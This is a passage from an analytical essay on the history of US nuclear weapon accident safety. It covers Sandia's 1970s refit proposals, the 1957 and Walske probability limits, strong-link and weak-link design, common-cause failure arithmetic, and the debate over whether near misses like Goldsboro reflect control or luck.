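In late 1973 Bob Peurifoy, the new head of weapon development at Sandia, reviewed the stockpile in light of these findings. He concluded that the aircraft-delivered weapons needed urgent attention and proposed fitting older bombs with new safety devices.

The proposal first met resistance inside Sandia, where top managers' reactions in February 1974 ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect. They also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research. Stevens writes that these views prevailed. Peurifoy and Glenn Fowler, the vice president who supported the proposal, then took it to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the government's military nuclear programme, but got little response.

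They put their concerns on record in a letter from Fowler to Graves dated 15 November 1974, which appears in an appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). Fowler explained that engineers had designed most of these weapons for long periods in storage and occasional transport. In the early 1960s the military had begun keeping them loaded on aircraft, ready for use, but the designs had not been changed to suit this. For some types, the original requirements covered only one abnormal environment, fire.

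Fowler wrote that all the aircraft-delivered weapons fell short of the newer requirements. Their safety devices might not stay in a predictably safe state. Current might bypass them through charred plastic or melted solder, and stray voltages might operate them. An attachment to his letter listed faults between 1961 and 1974 in which aircraft wiring had affected a bomb, including cases where a ready/safe switch had moved. These faults occurred in ordinary service and pointed to the same weakness that had worried Parker Jones after Goldsboro.

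Fowler proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four more over the next decade. Until then, according to Stevens, Sandia wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risks of keeping these weapons on alert, and wanted the military to keep them on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

Graves and Donald Cotter, the senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, came to Sandia and saw the burned boards. Both reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason", according to Stevens. The National Security Archive explains that they took the presentation as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Stevens says officials responded to the letter mostly by delaying, demanding detailed studies of each weapon.

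Stevens worked on the safety programme and supported the refits, and so is not a neutral witness. But Stevens also praises the technical quality of the main study that came out of the delay, a joint review of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. Much of the material for Sandia's next attempt to get the weapons changed came from that review.

### "Do more studies"

By then, officials had been expressing confidence in the weapons for nearly twenty years. On 29 August 1958, a briefing paper for Eisenhower put the chance of an accidental detonation of a sealed-pit weapon, given proper safety controls, at "extremely remote" and said that "it approaches zero". Two weeks later, Hardtack II began its 18 safety experiments, which gave mixed results. Within a year, Osborne and Sayer had written their memo. The 1958 briefing based its confidence on the weapons' controls, not on the accident record,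 which was then very short for sealed-pit designs.

In March 1966, about two months after Palomares, the New York Times reported military assurances that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". The bombs had just been through a severe accident without a nuclear explosion. But readers could not have known that the same type of bomb had needed a refit to make it one-point safe, because the hydronuclear programme was still secret. Weaver writes that statements like these kept the public believing the weapons were safer than they were.

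Senior officials appealed to the clean record most clearly after the joint review. The National Security Archive, summarising R. N. Brodie's 1987 history, reports that the reviewers could not predict, for any weapon, the threshold at which certain abnormal environments might cause a nuclear detonation, or even show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". Taken at face value, that might have meant replacing the entire stockpile. The officials decided instead that, because no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to "do more studies" and improve safety gradually as new weapons arrived.

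There were respectable arguments for going slowly. Accidents had become much rarer since airborne alert ended in 1968. Replacement weapons were on the way, and a rushed refit would have cost money and taken up factory time. Uncertainty about a weapon's safety also doesn't establish that the weapon is dangerous.

But the clean record added very little to those arguments. It could only rule out a chance of detonation above about one in five per serious accident, and the review's question was whether the chance was close to one in a million.

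Sandia's engineers found the decision disturbing and then ranked the weapons by urgency. They judged four "time urgent" because of concerns about nuclear detonation: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Genie air-to-air rocket and the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile. Some of the remedies in Brodie's 1977 plan were simple, such as taking the B53 off normal alert and changing the rules so that crews would not load the Genie in peacetime.

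In March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile. According to Stevens, it accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other systems and recommended leaving out 17. Only three refits went ahead, although early retirements and deployment changes dealt with some of the other concerns. Sandia expected the first B28 kits to reach the Air Force in April 1983, more than eight years after Fowler's letter. Brodie still listed the same four weapons as a concern in 1987.

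New hardware did not always solve the problem either. The B61-5 bomb, which reached production in late 1977, had two safety components, but older F-4 fighters could not send the arming signals it needed, so the designers added an external switch that could bypass one of the components. The proposed safety rules would have kept that switch in the bypass position while the bomb was on alert. Sandia objected that F-4s had sent stray voltages to their bombs at least five times in four years, and that in one case a bomb's safety component had operated.

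### How the defects stayed hidden

A defect can go unnoticed in a weapon for years if only an unusual accident would trigger it. If a defect would cause a nuclear explosion in one accident out of a hundred, the 14 accidents that could have fired a weapon electrically had only a 13 per cent chance of revealing it through an explosion.

The defects most likely to stay hidden through a long clean record are the ones least likely to cause an explosion, so those the accidents failed to reveal are probably less dangerous. That is a good reason not to treat every burned circuit board as a narrow escape. But a defect that causes an explosion in one accident in a hundred could stay hidden too, and that rate is ten thousand times the American limit.

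The accidents had barely tested some dangers. In 1960 Los Alamos considered whether one weapon going off by accident could set off others stored or carried beside it, a problem code-named POPCORN. In June 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore wrote that they had extended the earlier analysis and that "there may be a problem". A joint group then spent about two years restudying how the military stored its weapons.

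Finding a defect also didn't guarantee a quick repair. Fowler's 1974 list included the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried, and he asked for it to be retired or repaired. In 1979 the Defense Department left the W69 out of the refit programme pending further reviews. The National Security Archive writes that senior officials took "evasive actions" during the 1980s when others questioned the warhead's safety. In 1990, after directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the Washington Post reported the problem, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney stopped the military from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. A congressional panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell also singled out the W69 that year.

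## How engineers reach one in a million without observing it

Officials chose the American limit of one in a million per accident in 1968, without deriving it from accident counts. Engineers combine what they know about individual parts to argue that weapons meet the limit. Their argument assumes that the safeguards fail independently and that the analysis is right, and accidents have hardly tested either assumption.

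### Tolerable risks and estimated risks

In the 1950s, military planners tried to decide how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. A 1955 Army study matched each major American disaster of the previous fifty years with a nuclear yield, based on the deaths and damage it caused. The Army inferred that the country, having survived those disasters, could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) used this work to propose limits for individual weapons.

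| Yield | Tolerable chance per year, whole country, peacetime | Limit per weapon lifetime, in storage | Limit per weapon lifetime, loaded on an aircraft or ready on a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
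| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To convert the tolerable risk for the whole country into a limit for each weapon, the planners assumed a service life of ten years and divided the risk among all weapons of that size. With a hypothetical 1,000 weapons above ten megatons, a national risk of one in 100,000 per year becomes a limit of one in 10 million over each weapon's lifetime.

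Later accounts often mention only two of the yearly limits, one in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford engineer Hellman traced these to the rows for more than 10 megatons and for 1 to 10 kilotons. Hellman also calculated that if the limit for the largest bombs allowed the same average loss as natural disasters, which kill about 500 Americans a year, one explosion would have to kill 50 million people. Hellman found this odd and suspected sloppy work. But the planners had set the peacetime limits at about a tenth of the disaster rate, which lowers the implied toll to five million, a believable figure for a very large bomb on a very large city.

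People have misread these limits as estimates of how the weapons would behave. Weaver, citing Schlosser's book, reports that for weapons loaded on aircraft the chance of a detonation in a decade was one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. These figures match a table that the planners used to check their draft limits. For ready weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons, the draft allowed about one detonation every fifty years. That averages 0.2 per decade, so the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent. For weapons under a kiloton, it allowed about one every two years, which makes a detonation within the decade almost certain. Weaver's figures therefore describe hypothetical weapons that only just met the draft limits. The planners thought the risk from the smaller weapons was too high and tightened the limits until every class had at least a 78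 per cent chance of going a decade without a detonation.

The planners did have some real estimates, which Sandia's engineers had made from component failure statistics, circuit diagrams and intuition. For sealed-pit weapons in storage, these ranged from one in a million to many orders of magnitude smaller. For weapons out of storage they were much larger, and most exceeded the limits that the planners had derived from the peacetime rate. The planners doubted that the services would accept any further loss of reliability, so instead of demanding safer designs they recommended a looser limit for ready weapons, based on the full disaster rate. This limit is poor evidence that the weapons were safe, because the planners chose it partly because the weapons could not meet a stricter one.

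The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project also assumed, as what it called an educated guess, that component failures would cause a tenth as many accidents as human error. It therefore set the limit for component failure in storage at one in a hundred million for all but the smallest weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a February 1959 Sandia survey, apparently by Carl Carlson, gave the same figure for the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error. The survey may have reached this figure independently, but because the two match, it may instead have reused the limit as an estimate.

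The heads of the three weapons laboratories were wary of such numbers. In a June 1959 memo, which Sandia Corporation reprinted in 1961, they discussed the goal that a weapon should work 99.5 per cent of the time. Nobody could afford enough tests to prove even that, so they thought it "senseless" to make the figure a formal requirement, and they said the same of safety figures. But they would accept a very small probability as a design goal, judged by the best available calculations.

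### The Walske criteria

By the mid-1960s the military was writing such figures into its requirements anyway. A typical one limited the chance of a nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, saw that this could be embarrassing, because a one-in-a-million risk for each of 10,000 weapons would mean a national risk of one in a hundred. Stevens recalls that Sandia's designers had meant one in a million for each weapon in an accident. Walske settled on that figure for accidents and a stricter one for everyday conditions.

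The standards Walske issued on 14 March 1968 limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctions of the weapon's components:

- In the normal storage and operational environments described for the weapon, the limit is 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
- In the abnormal environments described for it, the limit is 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per weapon exposure or accident.

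These limits apply to a missile warhead until launch and to a bomb until it receives the "pre-arm" signal. Sandia National Laboratories gives much looser limits after that point, one in 10,000 for a warhead and one in 1,000 for a bomb. According to Weaver, Walske also required the chance of a one-point safety failure to be below one in a million.

The limits assume that the weapon receives no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. Read literally, they do not cover a crew that arms a bomb by mistake, or faulty aircraft wiring that sends it a real arming signal. They also cover only the abnormal environments that somebody thought to describe.

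Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that the new standards were not expected to add to development times or costs, which suggests officials thought the standards roughly matched what the laboratories already achieved. For component failure in a ready weapon above ten kilotons, the limit had gone from one in 500,000 per lifetime in 1957 to one in a billion, 2,000 times stricter, but Walske's letter setting the new limit did not make the weapons already on bombers any safer.

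According to the National Security Archive, R. N. Brodie's 1987 history gives the standard as a risk of no more than one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons, in normal or abnormal environments. For normal environments, this agrees with Walske's limit if a weapon's lifetime is ten years. One in a billion per lifetime, times 10,000 weapons, is one in 100,000 for the stockpile over ten years, or one in a million a year. For abnormal environments, the two agree only if accidents involve about one weapon a year. The listed accidents up to the spring of 1968 involved about 2.5 weapons a year, so weapons that exactly met Walske's limit would have carried a risk of about 2.5 in a million a year.

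### Strong links and weak links

Stevens's new safety department at Sandia had to find a design that could meet the limits, and began by trying to work out how hard a full analysis would be. To avoid secrecy rules, the staff drew up the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, with switches much like those in early nuclear weapons, and had Sandia's fastest computer search for every combination of faults that could turn it on. There were far too many to examine, so engineers had no hope of doing the same analysis for a hydrogen bomb in a burning aircraft.

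So Stevens asked for a design that did not depend on probabilistic arguments. He wanted to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. The staff stopped asking how a system would behave in a fire and started asking whether it would behave as they had predicted. By the middle of 1969 they had the basic idea, which became known as enhanced nuclear detonation safety. Weaver describes it in terms of four principles.

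Isolation means keeping electrical energy away from the parts that can set off the weapon. A strong conducting barrier surrounds the detonators and the unit that fires them, so a loose wire or a lightning strike outside cannot send current to them.

A working weapon still needs a way to let the firing energy in. Following the principle of incompatibility, designers guard that opening with a strong link, a mechanical switch that stays safe when damaged and moves only when it receives a particular complex pattern of pulses. The crew's equipment sends the pattern when they arm the weapon, and the weapon itself does not store it. At Goldsboro, by contrast, 28 volts on the right wire would have been enough. A random string of 20 on-off pulses would match a chosen pattern about once in a million tries, and a strong link allows only one try, because a wrong pattern locks it permanently. Electrical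 noise in a crash is not random like this, so designers also pick a pattern unlike the steady voltages and repeated pulses a damaged aircraft might produce.

No barrier or switch can survive every fire, so the design also needs inoperability. One of the parts essential to a detonation is a weak link, built to stop working permanently before the barrier and strong links fail. As a made-up example, suppose a weak link fails at 250°C and the strong link holds until 600°C. A fire that heats them together will permanently disable the weapon long before the strong link fails. The engineer needs to know that the weak link will fail first, but not how hot the fire will get. A fire that heated the strong link much faster than the weak link could reverse the order.

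Independence means nesting several such subsystems that do not fail for the same reasons. The one-in-a-million figure depends mainly on this principle.

### What independence is worth

Two safety subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will both fail once in a million, if their failures are independent:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Testing subsystems separately makes the standard look achievable. By the rule of three, about 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Two subsystems would therefore need about 6,000 tests of parts, while showing one in a million directly would take about three million tests of complete weapons.

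Now suppose that one accident in 10,000 has some feature that defeats both subsystems at once. It might crush the barrier and push a live wire past both strong links, or expose a flaw in a material that both subsystems use. The chance that both fail is then:

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/9,900

The total has risen about a hundredfold, and almost all of it comes from the common cause, so adding more safeguards helps very little.

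| Subsystems, each failing once in 1,000 accidents | If independent | With a 1 in 10,000 common cause that defeats them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 910 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To claim one in a million for the whole weapon, engineers therefore have to show that common causes are also rarer than one in a million. They can't show that by bench-testing parts separately, because the danger is that the parts fail together. They would have to either test whole assemblies in realistic accidents, which would again take millions of trials, or argue from the design that no common cause exists.

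Sandia Corporation knew about this problem well before the new design. In 1961 it warned of "sneak" circuits, in which parts that are safe on their own become unsafe in combination. It also warned that weapon systems were becoming too complicated for any one group to understand in detail. Weaver likewise says that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

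Even a careful argument for independence may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this puts a limit on how much reassurance anyone can take from a very small calculated probability. Their main example was the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, but the reasoning applies to any calculation of a rare disaster. The full probability has two parts:

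P(detonation) = P(detonation if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(detonation if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a weapon has a calculated one in a million chance of detonating in an accident. Suppose also that there is a one in 100 chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and that a flawed weapon would detonate in one accident in 1,000. The possible flaw adds 1/100 × 1/1,000, or ten in a million, so the total risk is about eleven in a million. Improving the design until the calculated risk is one in a billion lowers the total only to about ten in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possible flaw, so reducing it means checking the calculation or building a weapon that would be fairly safe even if the calculation were wrong.

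Given the history of these weapons, a one in 100 chance of a serious flaw looks optimistic for the older safety arguments. Four systems entered service in 1958 before anyone realised that they might not be one-point safe, and designers relied for years on switches and circuit boards that later tests discredited. Stevens describes another case from the early 1970s, when engineers had just finished developing the W72, a warhead for a guided bomb called Walleye. The factory had built about five when tests showed that a strong current could char a circuit board and create new electrical paths. Sandia had production halted and the weapons recalled, and the designers added fuses. The tests caught the fault early, but the engineers had already thought the design was finished.

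But a weapon can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The W72 might have survived every accident it was ever in. If flawed weapons would detonate in only one in 100,000 accidents, then even a one in ten chance of a flaw would add only one in a million to the risk per accident. The accident record helps only a little in estimating how often flawed weapons would detonate, because it rules out only chances above about one in five. If the chance of a flaw is one in 100, the overall risk could still be as high as about one in 500 per accident.

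Engineers reply that with passive, fail-safe parts they need to know much less about the accident. Under the old approach, they had to predict which wires would touch, in what order solder would melt and where the current would go. With the new design, they need to know the melting point of a weak link, the strength of a barrier and how a switch responds to a wrong signal. No power supply or computer has to keep working for the weapon to stay safe. Weaver argues that designers can therefore understand how a weapon will behave without knowing the details of the accident.

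This is a good reply because it replaces a long list of guesses with a few claims that laboratories can test thousands of times, which leaves less room for mistakes. A flaw in one claim is also less likely to be disastrous if the other safeguards really are separate. But Weaver goes too far in concluding that a properly built weapon meets the limits "regardless of the accident type encountered". That still depends on the weak link failing first, the barrier holding until then and the factory having built both correctly. Weaver's own list of possible future surprises includes manufacturing flaws, accidents that engineers had thought impossible and crews handling weapons in ways the manuals don't describe.

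### How reactor accidents tested a calculation

For nuclear power stations, calculated accident probabilities can be compared with a record that contains failures. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways that equipment might fail and combine the probabilities. The weapons laboratories contributed to these methods. In 1969 Stevens proposed applying such models to weapon operations, and says that Sandia's program for solving fault trees proved valuable in a major reactor safety study about five years later.

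In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, the physicist Suvrat Raju (2016) used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's calculated accident rates with the accidents that had happened, and concluded that the record was enough to reject the calculations with very high confidence. A rough version of the test uses the operating record to the mid-2010s, which was about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were one in 100,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.15 such accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 2,000. At one in 10,000, we would expect 1.5, and the chance of three or more would be about 19 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the lower rate but hardly any against the higher one.

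Raju found that the conclusion held under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards had varied over time and between regions. This addresses the objection that the three stations had very different designs and that newer reactors are safer, so their accidents are weak evidence about a modern plant. Fukushima is also a clear example of a common cause, since one tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors and three of them melted down.

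The weapons record could not have exposed an error of the same size. Even if the true chance of detonation were ten thousand times the limit, the 14 accidents that could have fired a weapon electrically would probably have produced no detonation. The reactor calculations seemed credible until there were enough reactor-years and accidents to test them, and nobody has been able to test the weapons calculations in a comparable way.

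The weapons calculations may be off by less than the reactor ones, because weapons have the advantage of a passive design. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so most designs depend on pumps or other equipment continuing to run, whereas a weapon is safe as long as nothing reaches its detonators. Raju's result is best read as a warning about calculated figures in general, and is weaker evidence of how large the error might be in a modern warhead.

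### A design that has hardly been in an accident

Weapons with the new safety design, which uses strong and weak links, first entered the stockpile in 1977. The only accident listed since then, at Damascus, involved a warhead of an older design, so no weapon with these links appears to have been in an accident. The lesser incidents since 1980 did not damage any weapons, so they did not test whether the links would fail in the right order.

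The new design therefore has no record of surviving accidents. The clean record that people cite belongs almost entirely to the weapons it replaced, which had no strong links. If the new parts only add protection, it is reasonable to expect the newer weapons to avoid accidental detonation too, but this does not support the figure of one in a million. The evidence for that figure comes from laboratories, where engineers model fires, crashes and electrical faults on computers and check the models against physical tests of parts and whole systems. Many specialists find this evidence convincing. Weaver reports that participants at a 2012 workshop on weapon safety and security generally had little concern about the safety of existing warheads and worried much more about security, cost and command.

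The argument also has to stay sound as weapons age and engineers retire. The United States stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s, and the laboratories lost much of their experience before work began in the mid-2000s on the W76-1, a refurbished submarine warhead. Its engineers had to find out why earlier designers had made their choices before they could develop their own safety design.

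## Whether near misses show control or luck

Sandia's film *Always/Never* includes two readings of the Goldsboro accident. In Wellerstein's transcript, a speaker says that some people could say the parachute bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one operated and that the last one prevented a nuclear detonation. MiGFlug's *One Switch From Armageddon* identifies the speaker as Bill Stevens, who had led Sandia's safety department. The whole film is just as divided. Burr points out that it has a chapter called "Accidents Will Happen" but ends with a tribute to the safety programme's "proud legacy".

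The two readings rest on the same facts but differ on how likely the ready/safe switch was to be at "arm" after a crash like that one.

The film also gives a reason to suspect that the chance was high. Portside's *US Atomic Bomb Detonation Avoided by 'The Slightest Margin of Chance'*, a repost of a Guardian report, names Charlie Burks as the former Sandia engineer who mentions the thirty-odd incidents in which a ready/safe switch moved by mistake. Burks adds that "we are fortunate" the Goldsboro weapons did not have the same problem. Schlosser went further, telling the Guardian that Sandia's experts knew the switch "to be defective". The earlier incidents are a good reason to distrust this type of switch, but Burks was saying that the two at Goldsboro had not moved by mistake.

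At the other extreme, the rebuttal in SW VandeCarr's thread says the bomb came "Not at all" close to a nuclear explosion. One poster objected that this only restated that there had been no explosion. Another replied that investigators had examined the recovered switches and so were not assuming anything. Both were partly right, because an inspection can establish a switch's position but not how often similar switches would end up in that position.

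Some accounts have also exaggerated the danger from the buried bomb. Free Government Information (2014) reproduces a National Security Archive announcement that the bomb could have detonated if the impact had not damaged its switch contacts. But the bomb's high-voltage battery had never fired, so it could not have charged the X-unit even with the contacts closed. Another version of the announcement, the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), says the parachute bomb came closest to detonating.

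### What counts as luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has tried to define luck precisely. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he observed that political and military leaders had long acknowledged nuclear luck, but scholars had not accounted for it. He defines a good outcome as lucky if it does not come from control practices, meaning the equipment, rules and training meant to produce it. *The nuclear gamble*, an article about his research project from the European Commission's CORDIS service, gives technical failures and breaches of protocol as examples of what has averted catastrophe in this way. A broken part that happens to stop a bomb from firing would count as luck, and so would an officer preventing a launch by ignoring the rules.

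People may call an outcome lucky because no control produced it, or because it was improbable beforehand, like surviving Russian roulette with five chambers loaded. An outcome that no control produced can still have been very likely. If a bomb falls in mud and its explosive does not detonate, nobody arranged for the mud, but the explosive might well not have detonated on rock either.

When only one safeguard prevents a detonation, the margin is thin, but that safeguard is still a control practice and may be a very strong one. A bank that relies on a single vault door is lucky to keep its money if the door is often unlocked at night, but not if the door is reliably locked.

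Luck is also partly a matter of knowledge, according to *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019), because what counts as chance depends on what a person's model of the system leaves out. Someone who could have traced every wire as the Goldsboro bomber broke up would have known whether 28 volts would reach a switch, but for everyone else it was a matter of chance. To estimate the probability of a detonation, an analyst has to describe the accident in general terms, such as "a mid-air break-up with a Mark 39 aboard", and ask how often such accidents would end in one.

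These distinctions give different answers for different bombs:

- **The Goldsboro parachute bomb** was saved mainly by control, with a thin margin. Engineers had put the ready/safe switch there to block an unintended firing, and it did. Luck came in because nothing in the design prevented a stray current from turning the switch, and none did so.
- **The Goldsboro buried bomb** owed more to luck, although it was probably in less danger. Its parachute failed to open, so it reached the ground before its timer could finish. No designer had intended a parachute failure as a safeguard.
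- **The Palomares bombs** had been through a refit that, by the Los Alamos estimate, cut the risk of a nuclear yield more than a thousandfold. That is control, even though the bombs would probably have given no nuclear yield without it.

Palomares shows a limitation of Pelopidas's definition. The outcome there was likely even without the refit, so we can't confidently say the refit caused it. A definition based on causes can therefore miss a safeguard that mainly changed the odds of an outcome.

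### How close the close calls were

The French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais made the fullest case against the luck explanation in *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), which reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. Tertrais concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful. The incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", so on this view prudence and working safeguards explain the record better than luck does.

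Few of the 49 cases concern weapon accidents. The 37 crises are about whether somebody would decide to use nuclear weapons. The other 12 are technical incidents, a category that also includes false alarms in warning systems. At most 12 cases, then, could involve a bomb in a crash or fire. However prudent leaders were, they could not have kept the pins in the bombs at Goldsboro.

The best-known reply has the same limitation. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House that Pelopidas co-wrote, examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had "been lucky". It found that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Its cases include the 1979 training tape, the 1980 computer chip, and crises over Cuba and Kashmir, but it states that it did not examine weapon accidents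 of the kind Schlosser described.

Tertrais and the Chatham House report disagree partly about what to call the same behaviour. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw signs on his screen of an American missile attack, assumed that the equipment was faulty and did not alert his superiors. Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk that "Petrov did not go by the book." Tertrais's reasoning would count this as prudence, while the Chatham House reasoning would count it as luck, because the system depended on an officer who was willing to depart from the rules. It could easily have been both. It is more useful to ask how many of the other officers who might have been on duty would have done the same, just as it is useful to ask about Goldsboro how many ready/safe switches would have stayed at "safe".

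Those who agree with Tertrais can answer that repeated good judgement is unlikely to be a coincidence, and that armed forces select and train people for it. Lewis and colleagues ask how long this good judgement will last and whether it exists in every country with nuclear weapons. Pelopidas warns about survivorship bias, which is a stronger objection for nuclear war than for a single accidental explosion.

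Former senior officials disagree just as widely about launch risk. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who put the chance of an unauthorised missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry instead emphasised the role of luck in keeping nuclear weapons from being used.

For weapon accidents, the argument for luck comes mainly from Schlosser's research and from the political scientist Scott Sagan. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested two theories against the history of American nuclear forces. According to the more hopeful theory, organisations that give priority to safety, train constantly and build in backups can run dangerous technology with almost no accidents. According to normal accident theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both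 complex and so tightly coupled that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Sagan thought the history gave normal accident theory surprisingly strong support.

Backup safeguards can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule in 1968 had been watching the early-warning radar base there so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from an attack. Sagan noted that if its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

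In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) applies the same theory to nuclear alert and launch systems. Borrie argues that experience with chemical plants, deep-water drilling, space flight and nuclear reactors shows that some risks are endemic to such systems.

The theory fits Goldsboro fairly well, because one structural failure defeated several safeguards that had seemed separate. But a bomb is a much simpler system than a worldwide network of radars, aircraft and commanders, and engineers can design its parts to fail safely without human intervention. The theory is also hard to test against this record, because it correctly predicts that accidents will happen but not what fraction of them will produce a nuclear yield. If its supporters count every near miss as support and ignore the years without accidents, the evidence will always seem to favour it.

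Krepon doubted that luck could explain so many accidents without a mushroom cloud, asking, "Does every roll of the dice come up seven?" This would be a good objection if most of the accidents had been dangerous, because such a long run of luck is very unlikely. It is much weaker if only one or two were dangerous, because then only one or two outcomes depended on luck.

Few of these writers think luck alone prevented an accidental detonation. Even *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which warns that several bomber accidents nearly caused nuclear explosions, says that "at least some of the safety systems worked".

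Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *The reason we haven’t had nuclear disasters isn’t careful planning. It’s luck* quotes a passage that compares relying on another half-century without nuclear explosions to "betting our luck won't run out". The risk of accidents has changed, though, because armed bombers no longer fly on routine alert and newer weapons do not depend on a switch that 28 volts can turn.

### Adding up the near misses

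Engineers at nuclear power stations use precursor analysis to learn from accidents that didn't happen. A precursor is an event that could have been the start of a severe accident, such as the failure of a backup pump. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* describes a near miss at a reactor as a fault or error that raises the risk of core damage enough for the regulator to send an inspection team. Engineers estimate how likely each precursor was to end in core damage and then add up the estimates.

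The same method would work for weapons. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the conditional detonation probabilities of n accidents, the expected number of detonations is:

S = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

When the individual probabilities are small, the chance of seeing no detonations is about e^(−S).

To estimate p for one accident, the analyst takes the failures that happened as given and estimates how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail in those conditions. At Goldsboro, the pins had already come out of the parachute bomb and its firing sequence had finished, so p is the chance that the ready/safe switch would be at "arm". For a bomb whose pins stayed in place through a crash, p would be much smaller, because several more failures would have been needed to detonate it. A count of detonations doesn't capture this difference, since both accidents add zero to it.

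Feynman used similar reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written after the Challenger disaster in 1986. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Feynman argued that if the managers were right, a long series of flights would have shown nothing but success. If the risk was much higher, there should have been "troubles, near failures" along the way, and there were. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about one in 68, so the near failures were a much better guide to the risk than the managers' figure.

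The table below applies the method to the 14 accidents that could have fired a weapon electrically. All the probabilities are invented. Dyess gets one in 100, because the bomb's explosive detonated only months before designers began to doubt that several weapons were one-point safe. Yuba City gets one in 1,000, because a battery in one of its bombs fired. Goldsboro is calculated separately, and the other 11 accidents get one in 10,000 each. Only the figure for Goldsboro's last switch changes from row to row.

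| Chance that Goldsboro's switch was at "arm" | Expected detonations in 14 accidents | Share from Goldsboro | Share from Dyess | Chance of no detonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.112 | 89% | 9% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.022 | 45% | 45% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.012 | 1% | 82% | 99% |

In every row, Goldsboro and Dyess together contribute more than 80 per cent of the total risk, although the other 12 accidents make up most of the list. Even if each of the 11 milder accidents were ten times as dangerous as assumed, together they would add only about 0.01 to the total.

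No detonations is also the most likely result in every row. People who think that Goldsboro was very dangerous therefore need to believe in only one fortunate outcome, in January 1961, rather than an extraordinary run of luck.

The accuracy of the sum depends mostly on its largest terms. Nobody has a reliable figure for the switch, so the expected number of detonations in the table is uncertain by about a factor of nine, and adding more minor accidents would not narrow that range. The method is more useful for deciding what to research. Finding out how often ready/safe switches moved by mistake, and on how many flights, would improve the estimate far more than completing the list of bombs that fell off trailers.

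The analyst also has to decide how much of the accident to treat as fixed. The buried bomb at Goldsboro adds almost nothing to the total if we accept that its parachute failed. If we instead consider what would usually happen to two such bombs in a break-up, both parachutes might open and both timers might finish, leaving two switches that could fail. With a one in ten chance of failure for each switch, Goldsboro's contribution would double to 0.2. Hindsight can also lead investigators to overstate the danger, because they can nearly always think of one more thing that might have gone wrong.

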